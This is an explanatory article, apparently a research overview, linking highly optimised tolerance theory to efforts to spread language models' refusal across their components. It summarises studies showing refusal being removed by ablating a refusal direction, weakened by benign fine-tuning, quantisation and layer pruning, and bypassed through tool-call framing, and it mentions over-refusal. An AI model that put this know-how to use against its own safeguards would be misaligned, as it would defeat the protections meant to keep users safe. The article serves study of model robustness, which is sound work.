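# Highly optimised tolerance and the robustness trade-offs of spreading safety across a model's components

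## What does it mean to spread a model's safety across its parts?

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies train chat assistants built on them to refuse harmful requests, and in many present models that refusal depends heavily on a small share of the network's parts. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to spread refusal across more of the network so that the failure of one small part doesn't disable it. An older theory, highly optimised tolerance (HOT), gives reason to ask what drawbacks this change might have. Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed it to explain why systems optimised against expected hazards become fragile to unexpected ones. Whether that worry applies to language models depends on how the models work and what people mean by calling one robust.

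### One running vector, many parts

Nearly all of these models share an architecture, the transformer, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described in a way that makes its parts easy to tell apart. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two stages, a set of attention heads working side by side and then a bank of neurons, and both stages read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. For one token, a layer does this:

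*x*′ = *x* + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

*x*(next layer) = *x*′ + (output of the neurons)

At any depth, the vector is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call it the residual stream and compare it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers pass information to each other only through it.

An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another, so the vector at the end of a request can reflect a word near its beginning. A neuron is a simpler unit whose activation is a single number. Models have many of both. Three of the four models that Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads each.

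Because the outputs add up, a researcher can remove one head's contribution and see how this affects the rest. But the shared stream also limits how separate the parts are, so a thousand heads that write to it are not a thousand separate safeguards. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model there are already a hundred neurons below for every dimension they write to.

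### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to continue ordinary text. Fine-tuning then turns the model into an assistant that declines requests, by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Going by the list in *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), the usual methods are supervised tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI and preference optimisation. Supervised tuning trains the model to imitate sample answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kind of answers human raters preferred. Constitutional AI leaves much of the rating to an AI judge with written principles, and preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

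Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that models still answer some harmful requests, while users complain about refusals of innocuous ones. Researchers call these mistaken refusals over-refusal. It matters below because a model that refused everything would score perfectly if tested only on harmful requests.

These methods all act on the model's answer. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that such methods don't constrain how the model organises refusal internally. If a dozen attention heads are enough to produce a reliable "I can't help with that", nothing in the training signal pushes the model to use a thirteenth. Coalson and Hong classify present refusal mechanisms as fail-open, a term from conventional engineering for safeguards that let a request through when part of them breaks.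 A fail-closed safeguard would deny the request by default.

### Switching parts off, and finding a direction

The basic tool for checking such claims is ablation, which means switching off a head, a neuron or a direction to see what depends on it. The researcher may set the part's output to zero or replace it with its average value, then run the same requests again. Huang and colleagues stopped at 200 heads because around that point the models' answers became too short or incoherent to judge as either refusing or helping. A good experiment also needs a comparison, such as switching off an equally large set of parts chosen at random. Developers also use ablation in training, so that the model learns to work without the parts they switch off.

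A direction is a different sort of thing from a head or a neuron. It is a pattern across all the numbers in the residual stream, and many parts can contribute to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, estimated one for refusal by a very simple method. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the stream just after the end of each instruction, averaged each group and subtracted:

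*r* = (mean vector for harmful prompts) − (mean vector for harmless prompts)

If the stream held only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful prompts and (1, 2) on harmless ones, *r* would be (4, 0), because only the first average differs. Real streams have thousands of numbers, and the subtraction gives a different *r* at each layer and at each of the formatting tokens that follow the request. Arditi and colleagues therefore used another 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts to pick the *r* that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

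They then tested the chosen direction by removing and adding it in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but refusal fell sharply when the component along *r* was removed from the stream. Adding *r* made the models refuse harmless requests, in one case a question about the physical benefits of yoga. The direction therefore has a causal role in refusal. Researchers still use the same subtraction; *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for instance, uses it with 450 prompts of each kind.

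It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and allow that the direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger". Later evidence suggests that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, at least in some models, so a model can apparently represent a request as harmful without refusing it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in GPT-OSS the direction for harmfulness is almost at right angles to the direction for refusal (their cosine is 0.16, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle).

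"Spreading safety" can therefore mean spreading refusal over more attention heads or over more directions, and different training methods pursue these two aims. Suppose two hundred heads each write a little to the same refusal direction. Losing any ten of them would hardly matter, but suppressing that direction would cancel the contributions of all two hundred. Spreading safety also does not require redundancy, where several parts can each do the same job. In distributed robustness, the parts have different jobs, and their interactions compensate for the loss of one.

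### What a deployed model runs into

The most familiar disturbance is a jailbreak, a prompt crafted to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks disguise the request by rewording it, and others come from an automated search. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack. The attacker changes only the text, not the network.

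When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers set during training), other people can alter the network itself. Michigan Public reported that, in May 2026, the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models edited to remove refusal, up from about 600 in 2024. Internal damage can also be accidental. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), hardware faults and random noise in the weights or activations may be enough to degrade a model's safety behaviour, even though they are much simpler changes than a targeted edit.

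Customers fine-tune models every day, usually for innocent reasons. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only benign data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least ten percentage points. Yet a simple classifier fitted to each original model could still separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version when it read the model's internal activations at the end of the request. At the last token before the answer, however, the activations for harmful requests had drifted towards those for harmless ones. The models still distinguished the two kinds of request, but the link between that distinction and refusal had weakened. This suggests that a developer would learn little about how secure refusal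 is by counting the parts that recognise harm.

Compression makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), compressing models by cutting out whole layers reduced refusal of unsafe prompts from between 66 and 97 per cent, depending on the model family, to between 29 and 51 per cent. Quantisation, a gentler and far more common method, rounds each weight to one of a few values. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format and found ten in which text quality held up while refusal fell by roughly 11 to 68 points. In the worst of these, the text quality score rose.

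Quantisation can shift a model's safety in either direction. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three small models. One quantised copy complied with jailbreaks 10.3 points less often than its original, while another was more likely to continue a harmful reply once given its opening words. The size of the rounding error did not predict its effect. Random errors of the same size had almost no effect on average, and reversing the sign of the real error reversed the shift.

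Finally, the kind of request may change while the model stays the same. Many models now work as agents, which act by calling tools such as a database or an email program. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful tasks as conversation and as tool calls. All eight refused less often when given tool calls, by 15.5 to 84.4 points, though no one had attacked them or altered their weights. Much of the drop appeared as soon as the models could see the tools, even when they were told to answer in ordinary prose.

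### Robust to what?

There are many ways to disturb a model, so calling it "robust" conveys very little on its own. In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) call a stated property of a stated system robust if it persists under a stated set of perturbations. A perturbation is any change to the system's inputs, parts or surroundings that might disturb its function. Fragility is also specific to a property and a perturbation. It is a large, harmful change in a stated property that follows from a specific perturbation, which may be small. By these definitions, the same system can be both robust and fragile, and Alderson and Doyle think that highly evolved systems, living or engineered, generally are.

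A single score could not describe how robustly Llama-3.1-8B, an open chat model that appears in two of the studies above, refuses harmful requests. As released, it complied with 0.7 per cent of Cao and colleagues' harmful requests. After benign fine-tuning, that figure depended on the training data. It was at most 1.4 per cent with school mathematics problems or medical exam questions, but between 34 and 59 per cent with general instructions or programming tasks. When Rodríguez and colleagues moved their harmful tasks from conversation to tool calls, the same model's refusal rate dropped from 94 per cent to under 10.

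How much change to tolerate is also a choice. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) defines robustness in machine learning by what should stay stable, what varies, the range over which it varies, and a tolerance. For a model whose refusal is spread across its parts, these might be the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests, the attention heads, the loss of any fifty of them, and a fall of five points. Published studies set different tolerances. Kaya counts a compressed copy as equivalent to its original only if the shift is reliably within five points, whereas Cao and colleagues set the limit at ten, so a seven-point rise in compliance would fail Kaya's test but pass Cao's.

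The definition also implies that extra parts alone make a system robust only to some problems. Alderson and Doyle call redundancy a "limited and blunt tool" because it helps when components fail but does nothing about the outside environment. Their example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose backup flight computer ran the same software as the primary. The backup made the rocket more robust to a broken computer but not to a software bug. A bug crashed both computers, the backup moments before the primary, and the rocket was lost. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards.

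### Refusal is not the whole of safety

Nearly all the studies of spread-out safety measure refusal, because it is easy to provoke and count. People also want other things from a model, such as honesty, and there is little reason to assume that the network arranges these in the same way. Kadadekar tests truthfulness and bias separately from refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction, scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by one to three and a half points in the largest model of each family. The researchers suggest this happened because TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects models refuse anyway, so the drop need not mean that refusal and honesty are linked.

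The evidence is more direct for agents. In the seven models where Rodríguez and colleagues could compare neurons, those that contributed most to the harm signal in conversation were partly different from those that contributed most for tool calls. Switching off either set did more damage on its own kind of request than on the other. A training method that spread the conversational signal over many more neurons might therefore leave an agent's conduct unchanged. Even in conversation, refusal varies between models. Of the four models in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, two seem to refuse because of harm specifically and one because of broader moral content, while the fourth is unclear.

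A claim that training has made a model safer by spreading its refusal therefore applies, at most, to one property and the perturbations tested. These are usually the loss of certain heads, neurons or directions, and a handful of known jailbreaks. The effects outside that set remain unknown, so training that helps refusal survive the loss of some parts could also make it weaker against something else.

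## Why does a design optimised against known hazards become fragile to others?

The argument that protecting a design against known hazards makes it fragile to others began with an imaginary forest in Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, a preprint from December 1998. Carlson and Doyle chose the forest because it seemed to them the simplest setting for the idea. They stress that it does not realistically represent any particular system and has little to do with forest management. The forest is useful because a reader can follow every step from optimisation to fragility.

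### A forest on a grid

The forest is a square lattice. In Carlson and Doyle's numerical examples it has 32 sites on each side, or 1,024 in all, and every site either holds a tree or is empty. A single spark then lands somewhere. On an empty site it does nothing. On a tree it starts a fire, which spreads to the neighbouring trees above, below, left and right, then to their neighbours, until it has burned the whole connected group, or cluster. The yield, *Y*, is the share of sites that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

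*Y* = *ρ* − ⟨*f*⟩

Here *ρ* is the density of trees before the fire and ⟨*f*⟩ is the average share of the lattice that burns. Each extra tree raises *ρ*, but it may also join two clusters and so raise ⟨*f*⟩. Only empty sites protect the forest, and each one means one fewer tree.

Suppose nobody plans the forest and trees grow at random. When they cover less than about 59 per cent of a large lattice, the clusters stay small and a fire burns a negligible share of it. Above this critical density, one cluster stretches across the whole lattice. If that cluster holds a share *P* of all sites, the spark hits it with probability *P* and burns that share of the lattice, so the yield at density *ρ* is *ρ* − *P*². The yield peaks at a density of around 0.59 and falls towards zero as the forest fills.

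A planner who knows something about the sparks can do far better. In the extreme case, a planner who knows exactly where the spark will land leaves that one site empty and plants the other 1,023. Nothing burns, and the yield is 0.999. But those trees form a single cluster, so a spark on any other site would destroy the whole forest. A planner who considers every site equally likely would instead divide the forest into equal patches. For example, two empty rows and two empty columns make nine patches of 100 trees. The yield is about 0.79 on average, and at least 0.78 wherever the spark lands.

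Carlson and Doyle were more interested in a planner between these extremes, who knows that some places are riskier than others. In their main example, sparks are most common in the upper left corner and quickly become rare away from it. They started with an empty lattice and planted one tree at a time, always on the site that gave the highest expected yield at that step. With nine tenths of the lattice planted, this method compares only about a hundred sites for the next tree, while the number of possible layouts at that density has more than 140 digits. Even so, it produced yields above 0.9.

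Unlike a random forest, the resulting forest consists of compact patches separated by unbroken lines of empty sites, called firebreaks. The patches are smaller where sparks are more common. Carlson and Doyle found the same pattern when they allowed only straight firebreaks across the lattice and searched for the best number and positions.

### A stray tree and a moved spark

This forest fails badly in two situations that the planner left out of the calculation. One is a flaw in the layout. If a tree grows on a single site in a firebreak, fire can spread through it to the next patch. Suppose a patch of 20 trees receives one spark in ten, and the neighbouring patch of 100 trees receives one in fifty. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.02 × 100, or 4 trees. A stray tree in the gap joins them into one patch of 121 trees that receives 12 per cent of the sparks, and the expected loss rises to about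 14.5 trees. Most of the increase comes from fires that start in the risky patch and now reach the safe one. In a random forest, a small change like this does not alter the distribution of fire sizes.

The other situation is a change in where the sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle took a layout optimised for a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution of sparks and let the sparks land uniformly instead. The probability of a fire then increased in proportion to its size, because a uniform spark is more likely to land in a large patch. The planner had put the large patches where sparks were supposed to be rare, so large fires went from exceptional to common. Moving the sparks makes no difference to a random forest, because no part of it is better protected than any other.

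A yield above 0.9 allows at most 102 empty sites, whereas the plain grid of nine patches uses 124. The optimised forest can do better than the grid with fewer empty sites only because it puts very few of them in the part of the lattice where sparks are rare, and this also leaves that part exposed.

Carlson and Doyle also give the example of water flowing through pipes. In a straight, smooth pipe, water can flow without turbulence at Reynolds numbers of up to 100,000 (the number rises with the speed of the flow and the width of the pipe). In rough or twisting pipes, turbulence sets in below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight roughness of the wall or a vibration can disrupt its flow. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, notes that an organism can likewise tolerate large changes in its environment but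 die easily if a toxin, injury or infection damages the mechanism that regulates its response to them.

### Four features, and a rival explanation

Carlson and Doyle call a layout that maximises yield under some constraint a HOT state, and they list four features that distinguish it:

1. high yield that is robust to the uncertainty the designer planned for
2. extreme sensitivity to design flaws and to perturbations nobody anticipated
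3. a specialised, structured layout that would almost never arise by chance
4. a power law in the sizes of failures

A power law here means that the share of fires of size *l* or larger falls off as *l* raised to a negative power. Large fires are rarer than small ones, but far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

Physicists already had an explanation for power laws in disasters, the theory of self-organised criticality that Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. According to this theory, a system's internal dynamics bring it to a critical point without a designer or fine adjustment from outside. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) describes a forest version in which a tree sprouts in each empty cell with the same fixed probability. The resulting landscape is homogeneous, whereas a HOT landscape has very uneven firebreaks. At the critical point the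 clusters are also fractal, with ragged shapes that look similar at every scale, unlike the compact outlines of planned patches.

Both theories therefore predict power laws, but they differ in what else they predict about a system. The random forest can be treated as a very primitive design in which the planner chooses only the density. *Design degrees of freedom and mechanisms for complexity* (Reynolds, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) makes this precise with a series of forest models that give the planner more and more choices. With one choice, the best yield is at the critical density. As choices are added, the planner can refine the spatial pattern, which produces the patches of a HOT forest and a sequence of robustness trade-offs that leave the forest fragile to unexpected hazards.

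In the preprint, Carlson and Doyle call power laws "the least consequential" of the four features, and they certainly are for the question of whether protection against one hazard creates exposure to another. A power law describes how often failures of each size occur over a long run of events. Very different mechanisms can produce one, so finding it would not show that a system had traded one kind of robustness for another. Its absence would not rule out the trade-off either, because the trade-off is already present in a system with only two parts, which is far too small to have a meaningful distribution of failures.

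### Where the protection goes

The pattern of small patches in risky places follows from a short calculation, which Carlson and Doyle published in a general form in 1999. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a hazard strikes at location *x*, *A*(*x*) the area lost if it does, and *R*(*x*) the amount of protection there. The designer wants to minimise the expected loss

*J* = ∫ *p*(*x*) *A*(*x*)^α d*x*

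where α sets how steeply the cost rises with the area lost. Protection reduces the area according to *A* = *R*^(−β), so a larger β means more effective protection. The total, ∫ *R* d*x*, is fixed. Substituting for *A* gives

*J* = ∫ *p*(*x*) *R*(*x*)^(−αβ) d*x*

At the best allocation, moving a little protection from one place to another cannot reduce the loss. The last unit of protection must therefore do equal good everywhere, so for some constant λ

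αβ *p*(*x*) *R*(*x*)^(−αβ−1) = λ

This makes *p* proportional to *R*^(αβ+1). Since *R* = *A*^(−1/β), the result in terms of area is

*p* ∝ *A*^−(α+1/β)

The optimal design accepts larger losses where hazards are less likely. In the forest, the loss is the area burned, so α = 1. A square patch of area *A* needs a firebreak whose length is proportional to √*A*, or *A*^(−1/2) per unit of area, so β = 2. The rule then makes *A* proportional to *p*^(−2/3). Where sparks are a thousand times as frequent, the patches should be a hundred times smaller. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the forest exactly and obtained the same exponent.

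The smallest case that shows the trade-off has two regions and α = β = 1. The hazard strikes region A with probability 0.9 and region B with probability 0.1, and the designer has four units of protection to divide between them. The expected loss is 0.9/*R*(A) + 0.1/*R*(B). The rule sets protection in proportion to the square root of the hazard probability, and √0.9 is three times √0.1, so A gets three units and B gets one. The table compares this allocation with an even split and a compromise.

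| Protection for A and B | Expected loss, hazards as planned | Expected loss, hazards swapped | Loss from one strike on A | Loss from one strike on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (optimal) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Compared with the even split, the optimal design's expected loss is 0.10 lower if the designer is right about the hazards and 0.43 higher if they swap. It remains better than the even split as long as at least three quarters of the strikes fall on A, so it can tolerate a small error in the estimate. If the designer is right, the compromise's expected loss is less than 0.03 above the optimal design's, and it removes most of the damage from a swap. The optimal design is fragile because the designer gave no weight to a swap, and the compromise is the best choice for a designer who sees about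 a one in five chance of one.

The gains and losses in this example don't have to balance. The three designs' losses under the two sets of hazards add up to 1.33, 1.07 and 1.00, so specialisation increases losses under one set by more than it reduces them under the other. The feedback theorem that Csete and Doyle apply to living cells is stricter, because it fixes a total that no design can reduce.

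The example also doesn't reproduce the forest's sensitivity to flaws such as a stray tree in a firebreak. If the optimal design loses half a unit of protection, its expected loss rises to 0.50 at worst, while the even split's can reach 0.65 after the same reduction. Uneven protection explains why a planned forest suffers when sparks start landing in different places. The forest is sensitive to flaws because a firebreak with a gap barely works, which is a separate cause, so a system could have one of these weaknesses without the other.

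### The price of insurance

If the compromise sacrifices so little yield, designers might be able to avoid most of the fragility. Carlson and Doyle say that engineers often back away from the peak yield, and that a planner can guard against flaws or several sparks by giving up some yield. Newman and colleagues calculated how much yield one such policy loses.

Their complaint about HOT applies even when the firebreaks are perfect and the sparks fall exactly as planned. A planner who maximises the average yield does not care whether the losses come as many small fires or a few ruinous ones, and the power law guarantees some ruinous ones. The same problem is well known from gambling, where a strategy that maximises the total return ends in ruin with probability one. Newman and colleagues therefore gave the planner a dislike of large losses. Instead of the average yield, the planner maximises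 the average of

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^*k* / *k*

where *s* is the share of the forest that burns and *k* sets the attitude to risk. With *k* = 1 the planner is indifferent to risk and the result is the HOT forest. With lower values, large fires count for more than their size. At *k* = −3, losing nine tenths of the forest is about 2,700 times as bad as losing one tenth, when it would otherwise be nine times as bad. Newman and colleagues call the resulting designs COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

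They compared the two policies on a lattice of 128 by 128 sites with Gaussian sparks. The mean yield fell only from 0.904 for the HOT layout to 0.900 at *k* = −3 and 0.888 at *k* = −5, while large fires became far rarer than the power law predicts and the probability of losing everything dropped to zero. They add that the loss of yield could be larger in other models, or where firebreaks are expensive.

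This covers disasters that the planner had already anticipated. Newman and colleagues only conjecture that COLD designs would also cope better with flaws and moved sparks, because their largest patches are considerably smaller. The two-region example supports the conjecture about moved sparks. With *k* = −3, the best allocation is about 2.35 units for A and 1.65 for B. The expected loss is then 0.44 instead of the minimum of 0.40, but swapping the hazards raises it only to 0.59, compared with 0.93 for the original optimum. The risk-averse planner protects B because a strike there would be terrible, however unlikely, and this protection remains when strikes on B become common. But risk aversion only reweights hazards that the planner has thought of. A third region to which the planner assigned no hazard would get no protection under either policy.

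The yield given up to guard against unexpected sparks also depends on how scarce protection is. A firebreak needs to be only one site wide, however large the forest. On a lattice of 1,000 by 1,000 sites, nine empty rows and nine empty columns make a hundred patches and guarantee a yield of about 0.97 wherever a single spark lands. A planner with perfect knowledge of the hazards could gain at most another 0.03. On the small lattice, tuning the layout to the sparks added more than 0.1 to the yield. A flaw also matters less in the large forest, because a stray tree in a firebreak would join only two of the hundred patches.

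Manning, Carlson and Doyle (2005), in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, treat this effect of size as a pathology of the lattice model. The area of the trees grows faster than the length of the firebreaks, so on an infinitely large lattice the firebreaks take up a negligible share of the space. Other HOT models avoid the problem by limiting the supply of firebreaks or explicitly penalising their use. This is reasonable for systems in which protection uses substantial resources, but it makes scarcity one of the assumptions behind HOT, and a system with ample protection need not face much of a trade-off.

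### Hares and tortoises

A safeguard that sacrifices little performance is still no use if designs without it outcompete those that have it. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, studied this in simulated forests that evolved. They began with 1,000 random lattices of 16 by 16 sites, with sparks most common in the upper left corner. In every generation each lattice had two offspring, and on average one site on one of the two changed from tree to empty or the reverse. The lattices then competed on yield for 1,000 places. Any lattice whose yield fell below 0.4 died.

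Half of the lattices were "hares" and half were "tortoises". The two groups differed only in how the researchers measured yield. For the hares, they drew a single spark in each generation and calculated what each lattice had left after it. For the tortoises, they averaged the yield over every possible spark, weighted by its probability, so a tortoise's score also reflected hazards that had not yet occurred.

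Both types evolved from random scatter into the familiar patches and firebreaks. The tortoises kept a diagonal firebreak towards the lower right, where sparks were rare. The hares lost theirs because in a typical generation no spark fell there, and a lattice with more trees scored higher. The hares' average yield was usually higher than the tortoises', but it fluctuated much more.

Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each type so that neither could vanish. The populations then went through irregular cycles. For long periods the hares held nearly all the places and the tortoises survived only in their reserved 50. Then a rare spark struck the lower right, the hares' yield dropped below 0.4, and all but their reserved 50 died. The tortoises were unharmed and multiplied into the empty places. Once the 1,000 places filled up again, the hares outcompeted the tortoises and the cycle restarted.

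When the researchers removed the reserved places, one type took over within about ten generations, essentially by luck. Tortoises persisted indefinitely if they took over, but hares eventually evolved to a point where one rare spark killed them all.

The tortoises' caution lowered their yield only slightly, but in ordinary times that was enough to lose them almost every place. This result is less encouraging than Newman and colleagues' figures. A planner who is free to choose risk aversion may give up little by doing so, but a system that competes on recent performance will tend to lose protection it has not needed lately. This can happen even if selection does not favour risk itself, provided the rare hazard stays away for long enough.

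The tortoises' scores came from the true probability of every spark, an advantage few real systems have. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the tortoises with lattices that were scored like hares but mutated slowly. The results were similar, although the firebreaks took longer to develop. Slow mutation can apparently substitute in part for knowing the probabilities, because a design that changes little from one spark to the next reflects a longer run of sparks.

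The probabilities of the sparks also never changed in these runs. The hares died out after an event that was rare but always possible, so the simulation does not show how tortoises would fare if the risky corner moved. A variant with several habitats comes closer to testing this. Lattices became generalists, with a roughly uniform grid of firebreaks, where sparks fell evenly, and specialists where sparks were concentrated in one area. The generalists almost never suffered a large extinction, but they yielded less than specialists in the uneven habitats. The specialists there eventually died out after a rare spark, and generalists that had migrated in replaced them. Their descendants then evolved into specialists.

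### Disputes about the theory

One criticism of HOT, made in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, is that it is hard to imagine a single designer optimising a whole complex system. Most engineered systems have many designers, each responsible for a small part, so the paper replaces the planner with self-interested players who decide independently. This matters because the resource rule assumes that someone can move protection from one place to another to reduce the total loss. Landowners who ignore their neighbours' losses would have less reason to give up trees for a shared firebreak.

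In the hares and tortoises simulation, random mutation and selection produced HOT layouts without a designer. Carlson and Doyle's method of planting one tree at a time also involves no view of the finished forest. But in both cases the yield of the whole lattice determines what survives or where the next tree goes. These examples show that optimisation needs no foresight, but they leave open what happens when the parts of a system pursue separate goals.

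Another dispute is over how quickly fires become rarer as they get bigger. Newman and colleagues calculated that, in two dimensions, the share of fires above a given size should fall as that size to the power −3/2, and their simulations agreed. Carlson and Doyle's earlier simulations had given an exponent of roughly −1, but Newman and colleagues suspect that those had too few data points. Real forest fires give about −1/2, which makes fires a hundred times bigger only ten times rarer, whereas the calculated exponent would make them a thousand times rarer.

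Manning and colleagues reply that the models describe different conditions. The exponent of −3/2 holds when firebreaks are dense and their number can vary smoothly from place to place. When firebreaks are sparse, a model that treats them as separate units predicts −1/2, which agrees well with the data for wildfires. They also analysed a one-dimensional model in which a limited number of cuts divides a line, and found the dense behaviour for small events and the sparse behaviour for large ones. That seems to settle the mathematical disagreement, but it makes the predicted exponent depend on which conditions a real system is in. They also accept Newman and colleagues' point that the power law can disappear at large sizes if the designer gives extra weight to large losses. The resource rule's basic pattern and the sensitivity to moved sparks are unaffected by either point, because they don't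 depend on a particular exponent.

The disagreement with self-organised criticality was sharper, particularly over mass extinctions, which some of its advocates explained by the internal dynamics of ecosystems alone. Zhou and colleagues tested that idea on their own lattices. A population started at the critical density evolved towards denser, structured forests. To make it settle at the critical point, they would have had to assume that offspring inherit only the number of trees from their parents. This is a strong argument that criticality does not explain their model, but weaker evidence about real ecosystems, because the model is, by their own description, a severe abstraction that ignores most interactions between species.

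It is harder to say how far the conclusion applies beyond such models. Carlson and Doyle (2002) claim in *Complexity and robustness* that a highly structured interior and "robust yet fragile" behaviour are inevitably intertwined, not accidents of evolution or engineering. The forest models support a more conditional claim, because the amount of fragility in them depends on how scarce protection is, how narrow a range of hazards the design aims at, and how much the designer dislikes large losses.

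Applying the theory to a real system also risks circular reasoning. Carlson and Doyle admit that the role of design in such systems is hard to measure, and they suggest that a system is probably HOT if its behaviour changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged or when structured parts are swapped for more random ones. But HOT is also supposed to predict this hypersensitivity, so someone who identifies a system as HOT because it is fragile cannot then cite HOT as the reason to expect fragility. The theory makes a prediction only if there is separate evidence that something optimised the system against a limited set of hazards and that protection was scarce.

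## What did Csete and Doyle show about robustness and fragility in biological networks?

Organisms could provide that kind of evidence, because natural selection has shaped their defences over a very long time. In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, a review published in *Science* in March 2002, Marie Csete, of the University of Michigan Medical School, and John Doyle argued that they do. Most of the review compares living things with aircraft and toys, and those conclusions depend on how good the comparisons are. But the review also contains a theorem about feedback that holds whether or not anything has optimised the system, so the theorem avoids HOT's problem of circularity.

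### What most of the parts are for

A Boeing 777 has about 150,000 subsystem modules, including roughly 1,000 computers. Csete and Doyle imagine removing nearly all the modules and putting the rest of the aircraft in a wind tunnel. Its lift, mass and cruising speed would be about the same, so a laboratory test would show nothing wrong, even though the aircraft would have lost the control systems it needs to fly outside the tunnel.

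Csete and Doyle think that cells are similar to aircraft in this respect. A cell needs only a few hundred genes to live, yet the bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,000. Biologists class fewer than 300 of these as essential, meaning that the bacterium cannot survive in the laboratory if it lacks any one of them. Csete and Doyle suggest that the "likely" reason for the extra genes is regulation that keeps the cell working when conditions change. They infer this from the aircraft, not from a count of what the other 3,700 genes do.

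The comparison also shows how ablation can mislead. If a researcher switches off a part in undemanding conditions and sees no change, the part may still be vital in other conditions.

### One snap for every brick

Csete and Doyle distinguish modules, which are a system's parts, from protocols, which are the rules for how parts connect and interact. They consider protocols far more important. In their Lego example, the bricks are the modules and the snap that joins them is the protocol. Because every brick has the same snap, children can build many different toys, replace lost pieces and add new kinds of brick. But slight damage to the snap at a key joint can make a whole toy fall apart, while heavy damage elsewhere on a brick hardly matters. The snap is also hard to replace, because a better design would not fit the bricks people already own.

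The ordinary snap is a compromise, but none of the alternatives is better in every respect. Smooth bricks could go together in any position but would come apart when knocked. Glued bricks would withstand knocks but would be hard to reuse, and a toy moulded in one piece could never become another toy.

Csete and Doyle count DNA replication and the process that makes proteins from genes among biological protocols. They assert that these create similar fragilities, but do not work through an example in the review. Alderson and Doyle give a fuller example from technology. The Internet's core rules, TCP/IP, let almost any application run on almost any hardware. Those rules have lasted through decades of change in applications and hardware, and so have weaknesses such as the Internet's lack of security.

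### New controls, new failures

The review's medical example begins with oxygen, which people need but which is toxic in excess, so the body regulates its concentration closely. The steady conditions inside the body also suit parasites, so the body needs an immune system to defend against them. That system can attack the body itself. In primary biliary cirrhosis, immune cells that have escaped the body's screening damage the bile ducts. Toxic bile acids accumulate, pressure rises in the liver's circulation, the blood clots less well, and virtually every organ can eventually fail. The standard treatment is a liver transplant, but doctors must then suppress the patient's immune system, which increases the risk of infections and tumours.

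A Lego robot shows the same trade-off on a small scale. A motorised toy with no sensors drives into obstacles. Sensors and software let it avoid them, but a small bug in the software could make it steer towards them, which the simpler toy could never do. Such a bug would do more harm than removing the whole control system.

These examples show that new controls can fail in new ways, but not that they add as much fragility as they remove. Often they plainly add less. A person with an immune system and some risk of autoimmune disease is much better off than a person with no immune system. Showing that the added and removed fragility must balance requires mathematics, which the review provides for feedback.

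### How feedback makes a sloppy part accurate

In Csete and Doyle's smallest model, an actuator does the work and a controller feeds a correction back to it. The actuator multiplies its input by *A*, and the controller multiplies the output *y* by *C*. A reference signal *r* sets the output that the designer wants, and a disturbance *d* adds to the actual output:

*y* = *d* + *A*(*r* + *Cy*)

Solving for *y*, with *F* = *AC* as the gain around the loop, gives

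*y* = *ASr* + *Sd*, where *S* = 1/(1 − *F*)

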